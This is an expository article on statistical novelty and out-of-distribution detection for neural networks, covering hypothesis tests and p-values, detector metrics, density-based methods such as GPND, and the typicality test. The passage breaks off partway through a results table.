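# Statistical novelty detection for neural networks: testing whether an input comes from the training distribution

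## What it means to test an input against the training data

Statistical novelty detection uses hypothesis tests to decide whether an input to a trained model comes from the same probability distribution as the model's training data. It suits systems that produce plenty of normal data and very little abnormal data. *Extending the Generalised Pareto Distribution for Novelty Detection in High-Dimensional Spaces* (Clifton, Clifton and colleagues, 2013) gives jet engines and hospital patients as examples. Research on neural networks mostly calls the problem out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) groups it with anomaly detection, outlier detection and open-set recognition because all of them involve finding inputs that do not belong to a reference distribution.

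Neural networks need such a test because a classifier has a fixed list of answers. Its last layer converts internal scores into percentages that sum to 100, so some answer on the list gets the highest percentage whatever the input. *DSDE* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, that labels photographed house numbers as dogs, birds and airplanes with nearly 100% confidence. A network trained on handwritten digits classifies a dog as a 7 and a cat as a 6, with at least 98% confidence. In *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026), an object detector draws a box around a giraffe and labels it a horse with confidence 0.96.

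*A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2018) argues that adding "none of the above" to a classifier's list of classes would require a far more complex model to cover everything that falls under "none". The alternative is a separate check that runs before anyone relies on the model's answer, an idea that goes back at least to Christopher Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994).

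### The test

Call the training distribution $P$. In the form that Geng and colleagues give it, the test of an input $x$ is

$$H_0: x \sim P \qquad \text{against} \qquad H_1: x \sim Q \ \text{ for some } Q \neq P.$$

An input that comes from $P$ is an inlier, and an input from any other distribution is novel. $H_0$ is the null hypothesis, the claim we reject only if the evidence against it is strong enough.

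Nobody has a formula for $P$, but the training set supplies thousands or millions of draws from it. All that is known about $Q$ is that it differs from $P$. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) makes this explicit by writing the alternative as a family of distributions, any of which would make $H_1$ true. The builder of a test can therefore find out how often it will flag an inlier by mistake, but not how often it will catch a novel input until someone specifies what the novel inputs are.

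The sample size is also one, far smaller than in ordinary statistical tests, so small shifts are hard to detect. Suppose $P$ is the standard normal distribution $N(0,1)$ and the novel inputs come from $N(0.5,1)$. A test that flags 5% of inliers catches about 8% of these inputs, but the average of a hundred of them would typically be five standard errors from zero. *Combine and Conquer* (2024) therefore uses tests of single inputs to spot anomalies and tests of whole windows of a data stream to spot a shift in the distribution.

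The test uses a novelty score $T(x)$, which can be any function that turns an input into a number and should be larger for novel inputs. (Many papers flip the sign.) It flags every input whose score reaches a chosen threshold. The false alarm rate is the share of inliers that the test flags, and the power is the share of novel inputs that it flags. Since $P$ is unknown, the threshold has to come from the scores of actual inliers, as Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features*.

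The p-value puts the same decision on a standard scale. It is the probability that a fresh inlier $X$ would score at least as high as the input did:

$$p(x) = \Pr\big(T(X) \ge T(x)\big), \qquad X \sim P.$$

If the score is continuous, the p-value of an inlier is uniform between 0 and 1. For $\alpha = 0.05$, let $t_\alpha$ be the score that exactly 5% of inliers reach or exceed. An inlier's p-value is at most 0.05 exactly when its score is at least $t_\alpha$, which happens 5% of the time. The same argument works for every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and a number that is at most $\alpha$ with probability $\alpha$, for every such $\alpha$, is uniform. Xue, He and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting Out-of-Distribution Detection with Multiple Pre-trained Models*, prove this using the distribution function of the score, and note that flagging small p-values is equivalent to using a threshold on the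 score. If many inliers share the same score, the p-value skips some values and is no longer uniform. The probability that it is at most $\alpha$ can then be less than $\alpha$, but never more.

In practice, one estimates the p-value by ranking the input's score among those of held-out inliers. Conformal p-values are a more careful way to do this ranking. With a classifier, one must also choose the null hypothesis. *A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection* (2021) tests either that the image comes from one of the class distributions or, more narrowly, that it comes from the class the network predicted.

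Uniform p-values for inliers don't guarantee that a test can detect novel inputs. A score that ignores the input and returns a random number also has uniform p-values for inliers, but at level 0.05 its false alarm rate and its power are both 5%. The p-value keeps false alarms at the chosen level for any score, while power depends on whether the score is large for the novel inputs that turn up. In a toy case from *FLatS* (2023), the inliers follow $N(0,1)$ and the novel inputs cluster around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, so a test that flags values far from zero will essentially never catch a novel input.

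### Three numbers that people call a novelty probability

"The probability that this input is novel" can mean at least three things, and a one-dimensional example shows how they differ. Let $P$ be $N(0,1)$ and the input be $x = 3$. Suppose that 1% of all inputs are novel, and that novel inputs are uniformly distributed between −10 and 10.

The density of $P$ at 3 is $e^{-9/2}/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.0044$. This is probability per unit of length, not a probability, and its size means little by itself. Clifton and colleagues report that the highest density of a standard normal distribution is 0.0635 in three dimensions and 0.0016 in seven. Even the highest-density point in seven dimensions therefore has a lower density than a point three standard deviations from the mean in one dimension. Densities also depend on the coordinates. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent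 Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show an example in which the point 0.5 has a higher density than the point 2, but stretching the axis while keeping the points in order gives the second point the higher density.

If the score is the distance from zero, the p-value is the share of inliers that lie at least 3 from zero on either side, which is 0.0027. Clifton and colleagues get the same kind of number from densities by computing the probability that a random inlier has a density at least as low as the one observed. Here, the points with densities that low are the same points that lie at least 3 from zero, so the probability is again 0.0027.

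The posterior probability of novelty comes from Bayes' rule. Novel inputs have density 1/20 = 0.05 everywhere on their interval, so

$$\Pr(\text{novel} \mid x=3) = \frac{0.01 \times 0.05}{0.01 \times 0.05 + 0.99 \times 0.0044} \approx 0.10.$$

Only the posterior requires assumptions about how common novel inputs are and where they fall.

| | As above | $x$ in units ten times smaller | Novel inputs spread over −100 to 100 |
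|---|---|---|---|
| Density under $P$ | 0.0044 | 0.00044 | 0.0044 |
| Two-sided p-value | 0.0027 | 0.0027 | 0.0027 |
| Posterior probability of novelty | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.011 |

In the original set-up, where 1% of inputs are novel, an input with a p-value of 0.0027 is an inlier nine times out of ten, because inliers are so much more common. If 10% of inputs were novel, the posterior probability that the input is novel would rise to 0.56, and the other two numbers would not change.

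A detector that thresholds the density may still make a hidden assumption about $Q$. Järve and colleagues show that ranking inputs by low inlier density is optimal if novel inputs are uniformly distributed. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) finds that ranking inputs by density gives the same order as an ideal classifier trained to separate inliers from uniform noise.

### What counts as novel

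The null hypothesis may not make the distinction that users care about. Suppose a detector was trained on daytime photographs that include horses but no giraffes.

A giraffe is an unseen kind of object, which the literature calls semantic shift. None of the network's labels is correct for it, so everyone wants it flagged. A horse photographed at night is also novel, because its pixels come from a distribution absent from training, but the label "horse" still applies. This is called covariate shift, and *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* also uses the term for changes of style and adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool the network). Whether to flag the night-time horse depends on whether the network still classifies it correctly. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, discuss this tension between tolerating a changed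 condition and detecting it, and propose a separate accuracy measure for it.

They formally define covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs with the relation between input and label intact, and semantic shift as a change in that relation with the distribution of inputs intact. Taken literally, the second definition means that a test using only the input has no power to detect semantic shift. Their benchmark, however, uses pictures from held-out categories, which do change the distribution of inputs.

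An input can be rare and still belong to $P$, such as a horse cut in half by the edge of the picture. Flagging such a rare inlier is a false alarm, and tests make this mistake systematically when some classes have few training examples. *Partial and Asymmetric Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) trained networks on a version of CIFAR-10 in which horses and ships are scarce. It found that the networks' internal features for these classes overlapped heavily with those for novel images, while the features for the plentiful airplanes and birds stayed separate. Miao, Pang and colleagues (2023) describe the same confusion in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition with Calibrated Outlier Class Learning*, and Udayangani, Dolatabadi and colleagues (2025) still list high false positive rates as the usual result in *Exploiting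 Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

Part of the remedy is to compare each input only with similar ones. Lee and colleagues construct a case where familiar objects score about 10 in small boxes and about 0 in large boxes, and unfamiliar objects score 2 higher in both. A single threshold misses every unfamiliar object in the large boxes. Ranking each box only against boxes of its own size finds them and spreads the false alarms evenly between the two sizes.

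Novelty also differs from error. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) ranked fourteen uncertainty methods by how well they detect novel images, and again by how well they find the inputs where the network does worse than the best possible predictor. On CIFAR-10 images with about fifty human labels each, the two rankings were almost uncorrelated (0.18 when the novel images were close to the training data, 0.04 when they were far from it). On a set of face photographs, the correlations were moderate, at 0.64 and 0.47 respectively.

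### Measuring a detector

Most papers report AUROC, the area under the curve that plots power against false alarm rate as the threshold varies. It equals the probability that a random novel input scores higher than a random inlier, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Lee and colleagues write it equivalently as one minus the average p-value of the novel inputs. In the running example, with distance from zero as the score and novel inputs uniform from −10 to 10, the AUROC is about 0.92.

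The other common measure fixes one error rate and reports the other. Paplhám and colleagues count novel inputs as the positives, so their "false positive rate at 95%" is the share of inliers that the test flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of novel inputs. In the example, that means flagging everything more than 0.5 from zero, which includes 62% of inliers. A detector with an AUROC of 0.92 can therefore raise too many false alarms to be useful in practice.

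The same name has a second meaning. Xue and colleagues, Geng and colleagues, and Lee and colleagues all count inliers as the positives, so their figure is the share of novel inputs that the test wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of inliers. For the same detector and data, that share is about 20%. When Geng and colleagues report cutting the false positive rate on CIFAR-10 from 11.07% to 3.31%, they mean missed novelties rather than false alarms.

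One can estimate a false alarm rate from held-out inliers alone. AUROC is defined using novel inputs as well, so estimating it requires them even if the builder of the test never used any. Whoever evaluates the test therefore has to choose the $Q$ that the test left unspecified. *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) describes the usual practice of picking a distribution that simulates the unknowns of deployment, such as a dataset with no classes in common with the training set. Xue and colleagues train on CIFAR-10 and test on images including house numbers, indoor scenes and textures.

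The resulting number depends on both the score and the choice of $Q$. Replacing the uniform novel inputs of the running example with the narrow cluster in *FLatS* lowers the same score's AUROC from 0.92 to about 0.06. Results on real benchmarks also vary with the novel inputs, though less sharply. Wang and colleagues found that Outlier Exposure, a method that trains on sample outliers, performed almost perfectly on small benchmarks but poorly on large ones. They attributed much of the early success to overlap between the training and test outliers. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports that no single score it tested worked for every kind of novel input.

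Researchers have drawn quite different lessons from an unknown $Q$, and five views of how to build the test, or whether anyone can, run through the literature:

- Learn the density of the training data and flag inputs where it is low.
- In high dimension ordinary draws need not lie where the density is highest, so test instead whether the input looks like a typical draw, by goodness of fit.
- The useful evidence is in the trained network's own features, and a novel input gives itself away by unusual activity there.
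- Take any score at all and calibrate it on held-out inliers, which yields a guaranteed false alarm rate without a correct model of $P$.
- No test has power against every $Q$, so a detector always rests on some assumption about novel inputs, and its builder should choose that assumption openly.

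## Novelty as low density under a learned model of the data

The oldest of the five views is based on how networks learn. Training minimises the average error over the training data, so each region of input space counts in proportion to the data it contains. Suppose a network's mean squared error on fresh inliers is 0.01. In a region that holds half of the training distribution, the mean error can't exceed 0.02, or that region alone would push the average above 0.01. In a region that holds 0.1% of the distribution, the mean error could be as high as 10. The network may still do well there, but its measured accuracy isn't evidence of that. An estimate of the training density therefore shows where the measured accuracy applies, and it can be made from the training inputs alone.

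### From a density to a decision

Christopher Bishop took up this idea in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (presented in 1993, published in 1994). His application was monitoring pipelines that carry a mixture of oil, water and gas. *Multiphase Flow Monitoring in Oil Pipelines* (1995) explains that neural networks are appealing here because many monitoring problems are too hard to model from first principles, but a statistical approach becomes feasible with enough labelled measurements. However, such a network also returns an answer for flows unlike any in its training data. Bishop studied how the novelty of an input relates to the reliability of the network's output. This tests the argument more directly than most later benchmarks, which only check whether a detector can tell two datasets apart.

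*Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) credits Bishop with the decision rule that most later work inherited, a one-sided threshold on the log-likelihood. An input is novel if its density is too low, and no density is too high. Järve and colleagues also trace to him the assumption that makes this rule a Bayes decision. Let $p(x)$ be the density of inliers and $\pi$ the share of inputs that are novel, and let novel inputs have the same density $c$ everywhere in some region. Then, inside that region,

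$$\Pr(\text{novel} \mid x) = \frac{\pi c}{\pi c + (1-\pi)\,p(x)},$$

which exceeds one half exactly when $p(x) < \pi c/(1-\pi)$. The right-hand side doesn't depend on $x$, so the decision comes down to a fixed threshold on the density.

In the earlier one-dimensional example, inliers are standard normal and 1% of inputs are novel, distributed uniformly between −10 and 10. The threshold is 0.0005, so the rule flags everything more than 3.65 from zero, which includes 0.03% of inliers and 63% of novel inputs. If 10% of inputs were novel, the boundary would move in to 2.92. The threshold depends on $\pi$ and $c$, and a builder who has only inliers can't estimate either.

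Other researchers of the time dealt with this differently. Smyth's *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems* (1993) combined a density model of the inputs with a classifier and used Bayes' rule, which required prior estimates of how likely known and unknown kinds of data were. Roberts and Tarassenko's *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection* (1994) instead tried to minimise the number of thresholds chosen by hand. Their density model was a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell-shaped components, which they grew to cover a training set of normal states. They then reused the threshold from training as the boundary for new data, and applied the method to finding epileptic seizures in a medical recording. Reusing the threshold removes one arbitrary choice, but it doesn't by itself set the share of new inliers that will fall outside the boundary.

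The uniform assumption matters even for detectors that don't use Bayes' rule. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2009) explain why in *Semi-supervised novelty detection*, using the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on hypothesis tests. The lemma implies that the most powerful test at a given false alarm rate thresholds the ratio of the novel density to the inlier density. Thresholding the inlier density alone gives the same test if the novel density is constant wherever inliers occur. They write that most work on novelty detection implicitly makes this assumption, and that the resulting methods can perform arbitrarily badly when novel inputs overlap with inliers and are far from uniform.

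Low density can be the best possible score even when novel inputs are not uniformly distributed. The derivation by Järve and colleagues only needs the ratio of the novel density to the inlier density to depend on $x$ through the inlier density, and to rise as that density falls. For example, if inliers follow $N(0,1)$ and novel inputs are normal with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2, the ratio grows with distance from zero, so low density is still the best possible score.

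Blanchard and colleagues also offer a way out for anyone who has a batch of unlabelled inputs from deployment. If $h_0$, $h_1$ and $h_X$ are the densities of inliers, novel inputs and the unlabelled mixture, then

$$\frac{h_X(x)}{h_0(x)} = (1-\pi) + \pi\,\frac{h_1(x)}{h_0(x)}.$$

The left-hand ratio ranks inputs in the same order as the ratio of interest, and a classifier trained to separate the unlabelled batch from the training inputs can estimate the left-hand ratio. This method can find novel inputs even where inliers are dense, because the batch will contain more inputs there than expected from the training data. It needs a batch with enough novel inputs, so it can't detect the first one when it arrives.

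### Reconstruction error as a score

A mixture of Gaussians may be adequate for a few sensor readings, but images have hundreds or thousands of pixels. Much of the early deep-learning work used an autoencoder instead of estimating a density. An autoencoder consists of two networks, an encoder $g$ that compresses an input into a short list of numbers, called the latent code, and a decoder $f$ that approximately reconstructs the input from the code. The novelty score is the reconstruction error $\lVert x - f(g(x))\rVert$. An autoencoder trained only on inliers learns to compress only inliers, so it should reconstruct other inputs poorly.

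Järve and colleagues describe a version of this idea by Graham and colleagues that uses a diffusion model, a newer type of generative model trained to remove noise from images. The method adds various amounts of noise to the input, removes the noise with the model, and measures how far the results are from the original.

However, reconstruction error can miss novel inputs. The images that a decoder can produce form a surface in the space of all images, and the error measures how far the input lies from its reconstruction on that surface. The error doesn't depend on where the reconstruction lies on the surface, so an input that the decoder can reproduce perfectly gets an error of zero even if no training image was close to it.

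### A density on a learned surface

Pidhorskyi, Almohsen and colleagues (2018), in *Generative Probabilistic Novelty Detection with Adversarial Autoencoders*, set out to include both pieces of information in one density. Their method, GPND, assumes that every inlier has the form

$$x = f(z) + \xi,$$

where $z$ is a latent code of $n$ numbers, $f$ is the decoder, which turns the code into $m$ pixel values (with $m$ larger than $n$), and $\xi$ is noise. As $z$ varies, $f(z)$ traces out an $n$-dimensional surface in the $m$-dimensional space of images.

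To test an input $\bar{x}$, the encoder first computes $\bar{z} = g(\bar{x})$, and the decoder turns this into a point on the surface, $\bar{x}^{\parallel} = f(\bar{z})$. Near that point, GPND replaces the curved surface by a flat one:

$$f(z) \approx f(\bar{z}) + J\,(z - \bar{z}).$$

$J$ is the Jacobian, the $m \times n$ matrix of the decoder's partial derivatives at $\bar{z}$. This linearisation is the first approximation and is accurate where the surface is nearly flat.

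The next step is a singular value decomposition, $J = U^{\parallel} S V^{\top}$. The columns of $U^{\parallel}$ are $n$ perpendicular unit vectors that span the flat surface, $S$ is a diagonal matrix of stretching factors, and $V^{\top}$ only rotates the latent coordinates. Adding $m-n$ more unit vectors at right angles to the surface gives a full set of axes for the image space. In these axes the input has coordinates $w^{\parallel}$ along the surface and $w^{\perp}$ away from it. Rotating the axes doesn't change a density. GPND then assumes that the two groups of coordinates are statistically independent, so that

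$$p_X(\bar{x}) = p_{W^{\parallel}}(w^{\parallel})\; p_{W^{\perp}}(w^{\perp}).$$

This is the second approximation. Pidhorskyi and colleagues justify it by assuming that noise mostly pushes a point straight off the surface.

For the first factor, the method treats the residual $\bar{x} - \bar{x}^{\parallel}$ as if it had no component along the surface. That is a third approximation, because nothing forces an encoder to choose the nearest point. The coordinates along the surface then depend only on the latent code, and the usual rule for changing variables gives

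$$p_{W^{\parallel}}(w^{\parallel}) = |\det S^{-1}|\; p_Z(\bar{z}).$$

The determinant of $S$ is the factor by which the decoder expands volume near $\bar{z}$. If the decoder spreads the same latent probability over twice the volume, the density halves. GPND estimates $p_Z$ by encoding the training images and fitting a generalised Gaussian distribution to the codes, so the accuracy of the density also depends on how well that distribution fits.

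The second factor covers $m-n$ dimensions, often far too many for direct density estimation. GPND assumes that noise of a given size is equally likely in every direction, so only the length $r = \lVert w^{\perp} \rVert$ matters. A histogram of the residual lengths of the training images gives the density of $r$, written $q(r)$ here. Dividing it by the area $A(r)$ of a sphere of radius $r$ turns it into a density over points. With $k = m-n$ and $\Gamma$ for the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions,

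$$p_{W^{\perp}}(w^{\perp}) \approx \frac{q(r)}{A(r)}, \qquad A(r) = \frac{2\pi^{k/2}}{\Gamma(k/2)}\, r^{k-1}.$$

The paper gives the exponent of $r$ as $k$, but it should be $k-1$ to match the area of the sphere. This step makes two approximations. It treats all directions equally, and it uses a single histogram for the whole surface, as if the autoencoder reconstructed every kind of inlier equally well. GPND accepts the input as an inlier if the product of the two factors is at least a threshold $\gamma$.

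In a simple example, $f(z) = (2z, 0)$, where $z$ is standard normal, and the second coordinate has noise with standard deviation 0.25. The surface is the horizontal axis, the encoder halves the first coordinate, and $S$ is the single number 2. The points $(2, 0.5)$ and $(2, 1)$ both have latent code 1, where the standard normal density is 0.242, so the first factor is $0.242/2 = 0.121$ for both. In the second factor, $m-n = 1$, so the "sphere" consists of the two points at distance $r$ above and below the axis, and its area is 2 for every $r$.

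| Point | Residual length | Factor along the surface | Factor off the surface | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.121 | 0.216 | 0.026 |
| (2, 1) | 1 | 0.121 | 0.00054 | 0.000065 |
| (8, 0) | 0 | 0.000067 | 1.596 | 0.00011 |

Doubling the residual from two standard deviations of the noise to four cuts the score by a factor of 400. Reconstruction error alone would miss the point $(8, 0)$, because the decoder reproduces it exactly and its error is zero. Its score is still nearly as low as that of $(2, 1)$, because its latent code is 4, which almost never occurs among inliers. The approximations are exact in this example, so the scores equal the true density. With the power of $r$ printed in the paper, the point $(2, 0.5)$ would score 0.052, twice the correct value.

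On images, the method's accuracy depends mainly on how well the autoencoder has learned the surface. Pidhorskyi and colleagues train theirs against two discriminators, networks that learn to tell real samples from imitations. One compares the latent codes with draws from a normal distribution, which pushes the codes toward a distribution that is easy to fit. The other compares real images with images decoded from random codes, which discourages the blur that autoencoders tend to produce. Blur would leave a large residual even for inliers. Training took about an hour on one graphics card. Testing an image took about 20 milliseconds for the Jacobian and 4 for the decomposition.

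### How well the density worked

The main experiment used MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits. Each digit in turn supplied the inliers, and the other nine supplied the outliers, which made up between 10% and 50% of the test images. GPND's F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, fell steadily from 0.983 with 10% outliers to 0.939 with 50%. The best earlier method that Pidhorskyi and colleagues compared it with fell from 0.97 to 0.88, although its published results came from an easier protocol that tested on the same inliers it had trained on.

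GPND's AUROC, which doesn't depend on the mix of inliers and outliers, stayed at about 98% throughout, so the fall in F1 doesn't mean that the detector got worse. F1 here treats inliers as the positive class (an F1 of 0.98 for outliers wouldn't fit the paper's other figures), so it is high whenever inliers are plentiful. A detector that accepts every image has an F1 of 0.947 when 10% of the images are outliers and 0.667 when half are. GPND's F1 exceeds that detector's by the most when half the images are outliers.

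Some of the comparisons look doubtful by the same standard. With 10% outliers, an ordinary autoencoder scored by reconstruction error got an F1 of only 0.848, which is worse than accepting every input and should not happen with a threshold tuned for F1. AUROC is the better guide because it needs no threshold. It was about 93% for reconstruction error and 98% for GPND. With thresholds that accept 95% of inliers, reconstruction error missed about 24% of the outliers and GPND missed about 9%.

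Some of this gain comes from the training method rather than the density. When Pidhorskyi and colleagues removed the discriminator that compares images but kept the density score, AUROC was about 95%, so better image generation accounts for nearly three of the five points. The other two points are the difference between a plain autoencoder scored by reconstruction error and one with both a density score and a controlled latent distribution, so they can't be attributed to the density alone.

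A second ablation on MNIST kept the trained network but reduced the formula to only the factor along the surface, only the factor off it, or only $p_Z$. The stretching factor $|\det S^{-1}|$ was essential to the factor along the surface, which makes sense because without it the score doesn't account for how thinly the decoder spreads the latent codes. The paper concludes that every component is needed.

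Results on objects and clothing were weaker. GPND's AUROC was about 0.93 on Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothes and shoes in the same format as the digits. On Coil-100, which has photographs of 100 objects from different angles, its AUROC fell from 0.968 with one object as the inlier class to 0.919 with seven. R-graph reached 0.996 or better on Coil-100, but it used a network pretrained on a large photograph collection, while GPND learned from about 70 images per object.

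The hardest comparison was with ODIN, a method that scores an input by the confidence of a trained classifier after a small adjustment to the input. The inliers were CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 (the version with a hundred categories), and the novel images came from other photograph collections. These are the AUROC figures in percent, with the better of the two classifiers that ODIN used:

| Inliers | Novel images | ODIN | GPND |
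|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 99.1 | 90.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, resized | 98.5 | 96.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN, resized | 99.2 | 98.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | iSUN | 98.8 | 96.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 97.1 | 89.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, resized | 90.7 | 95.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN, resized | 91.5 | 98.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | iSUN | 90.1 | 96.2 |

ODIN won every comparison on CIFAR-10, and GPND won three of four on CIFAR-100. Pidhorskyi and colleagues suggest that a classifier's output becomes less accurate as the number of classes grows, and that GPND is less affected because it uses no labels.

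The two TinyImageNet rows use photographs from the same collection, but the method of fitting them into 32 by 32 pixels also made a large difference to GPND's results. With CIFAR-10 as inliers, GPND missed 29.1% of the cropped images and 11.8% of the resized ones. With CIFAR-100 as inliers, it missed 33.2% of the cropped images and 15.0% of the resized ones. A plausible reason is that shrinking a whole photograph packs more detail into each pixel than cropping it does, and autoencoders reproduce fine detail worst. If so, part of GPND's success on CIFAR-100 reflects image texture rather than unfamiliar content.

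Later work still used a learned density but changed the model or the space. *Beyond the Known* (Asad, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) kept GPND's linearised surface and used a lighter network. It reports an F1 on MNIST of 0.989 with 10% outliers and 0.972 with 50%. The improvement is clear at the upper end, but GPND had already nearly solved this task.

Järve and colleagues investigated whether the problem came from using pixels. They trained a diffusion model on the inner features of an image classifier and computed the likelihood of each input's features. The AUROC was 0.869 with CIFAR-10 as inliers and CIFAR-100 as novel images, and 0.731 with the roles reversed. These two datasets resemble each other much more than either resembles random noise or a different digit, so the figures aren't comparable with GPND's. They claim only that densities in feature space can compete with the leading methods.

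### Two limits of the score

GPND's "novelty probability" is a density, so a user can't judge from its size alone whether an input is novel. In the worked example, the point $(2, 0.5)$ scored 0.026. Because the true distribution is known there, we can calculate that 8% of inliers have a density at least that low and would be falsely flagged by a threshold at that value. The same calculation gives 0.02% for $(2, 1)$. On images, the fitted density is only an approximation, and the formula doesn't give these percentages.

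Pidhorskyi and colleagues meant their method for settings where only inliers are available, but on MNIST they set its threshold $\gamma$ to the value with the highest F1 on a validation set that contained outliers. The best value depends on the number and kind of outliers in the set, and the procedure does not fix the false alarm rate in advance. They also chose the number of latent dimensions by validation F1, though values from 16 to 64 made no significant difference.

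The other limit comes from the number of dimensions. A CIFAR image has $32 \times 32 \times 3 = 3{,}072$ pixel values, and GPND used 256 latent dimensions for it, so the factor off the surface contains $r^{-2{,}815}$, where $r$ is the length of the residual. If $r$ increases by 1%, this geometric term alone lowers the log density by $2{,}815 \times \ln 1.01 \approx 28$ nats (units of natural logarithm), which divides the density by more than a trillion.

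No other term in the formula changes that much. If the latent codes are standard normal, the log of $p_Z$ varies between inliers with a standard deviation of about 11 nats. Increasing all 256 stretching factors by 1% lowers the log density by 2.5 nats. Even with 50,000 training images, the fullest and emptiest occupied bins of the residual histogram can differ by at most 11 nats. The score will therefore tend to rank CIFAR images by the length of their residuals, which is the reconstruction error that GPND was meant to improve on. The ablation of the formula used only MNIST, where the effect is smaller because, with 784 pixels and 16 latent dimensions, a 1% longer residual lowers the log density by about 8 nats.

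The derivation is correct, and the true density behaves the same way if the noise really is spread evenly over 2,816 dimensions. As a result, a smooth, simple picture of anything can get a far higher density than a typical training image if it leaves a slightly shorter residual. Researchers soon found other generative models that assigned higher likelihoods to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones.

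## Novelty as an atypical draw, tested by goodness of fit

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) reported the best-known case in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained Glow on the everyday photographs of CIFAR-10. Glow is a normalising flow, an invertible network that turns an image into Gaussian noise and back, which makes its likelihoods exact. It gave higher likelihoods to SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, than to the CIFAR-10 photographs.

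The paper reports likelihood in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. The average was 3.46 for CIFAR-10 test photographs and 2.39 for house numbers, a gap of about 2,300 nats per image over 3,072 pixel values. The whole distribution of likelihoods shifted, so a few odd images can't explain the gap.

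The same thing happened with other pairs of datasets. Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST gave higher likelihoods to handwritten digits, and Glow trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, gave higher likelihoods to house numbers. The effect isn't symmetric, since Glow trained on house numbers gave lower likelihoods to CIFAR-10 photographs. Two other models trained on CIFAR-10 also gave higher likelihoods to house numbers: PixelCNN, which predicts an image one pixel at a time, and a variational autoencoder (VAE), a probabilistic version of the autoencoder.

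A detector that flags low likelihoods therefore does much worse than chance on this pair. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports an AUROC of 0.064. Reversing the score wouldn't solve the problem, because the same kind of model gives celebrity portraits lower likelihoods than CIFAR-10 photographs, and the unreversed score separates those two datasets with an AUROC of 0.914.

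Yet Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) point out in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* that Glow trained on CIFAR-10 never generates anything that looks like a house number. They propose testing whether an input looks like something the model would generate, rather than whether its density is high. Researchers dispute whether typicality also explains the high likelihoods, but the test can be judged separately.

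### Where the draws of a Gaussian lie

Let $X$ have $d = 3{,}072$ independent standard normal coordinates, one for each pixel value of a CIFAR image. Its log density is

$$\log p(x) = -\frac{d}{2}\log 2\pi - \frac{1}{2}\lVert x\rVert^2,$$

which is highest at the origin. The squared length $\lVert X\rVert^2$ is a sum of 3,072 terms with mean 1 and variance 2, so it has mean 3,072 and standard deviation $\sqrt{6{,}144} \approx 78$. Almost all draws therefore lie in a thin shell about 55.4 from the origin.

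Draws don't land near the origin because that region has so little volume. A thin shell of radius $r$ has a volume proportional to $r^{3071}$ and a density proportional to $e^{-r^2/2}$. The product of the two, which determines how many draws land in the shell, peaks at $r = \sqrt{3{,}071} \approx 55.4$.

An input with squared length 2,800 has a log density $(3{,}072 - 2{,}800)/2 = 136$ nats above that of a typical draw, so a test that flags low density gives it a p-value above 0.999. But 2,800 is 3.5 standard deviations below the mean, and fewer than one draw in 5,000 has a squared length that small. At the origin, the log density is 1,536 nats above that of a typical draw, and the squared length is 39 standard deviations below the mean.

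### The typicality test

Information theory has a definition of the typical set that doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution. The entropy $H$ is the average of $-\log p(X)$ over draws from $p$. For a tolerance $\epsilon$, the typical set contains every $x$ with

$$\big|-\log p(x) - H\big| \le \epsilon.$$

For the Gaussian above, $H = \frac{d}{2}(1 + \log 2\pi)$. The absolute difference between $-\log p(x)$ and $H$ is $\frac12\big|\lVert x\rVert^2 - d\big|$, so the typical set is a shell around radius $\sqrt d$. The typicality test uses this difference as its novelty score and flags likelihoods that are too high as well as those that are too low. Under this test, the input with squared length 2,800 has a p-value of about 0.0005.

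Nalisnick and colleagues designed the test for a batch of $M$ inputs that are either all inliers or all novel:

$$T = \left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) - H\right|.$$

Averaging $-\log p$ over several draws makes small shifts easier to detect. In the Gaussian example, its standard deviation falls from 39 nats for one draw to 7.8 nats for the average of 25.

The entropy of a neural model has no formula, so they estimate it by averaging $-\log p$ over the training images. For the threshold, they draw 50 batches of size $M$ from held-out inliers, compute $T$ for each, and take the 99th percentile. The observed false alarm rates ranged from about 0% to 5%, against the intended 1%. These are the shares of novel batches that the test flagged with Glow as the model (ImageNet is a large and varied photograph collection):

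| Inliers | Novel images | 2 per batch | 10 per batch | 25 per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
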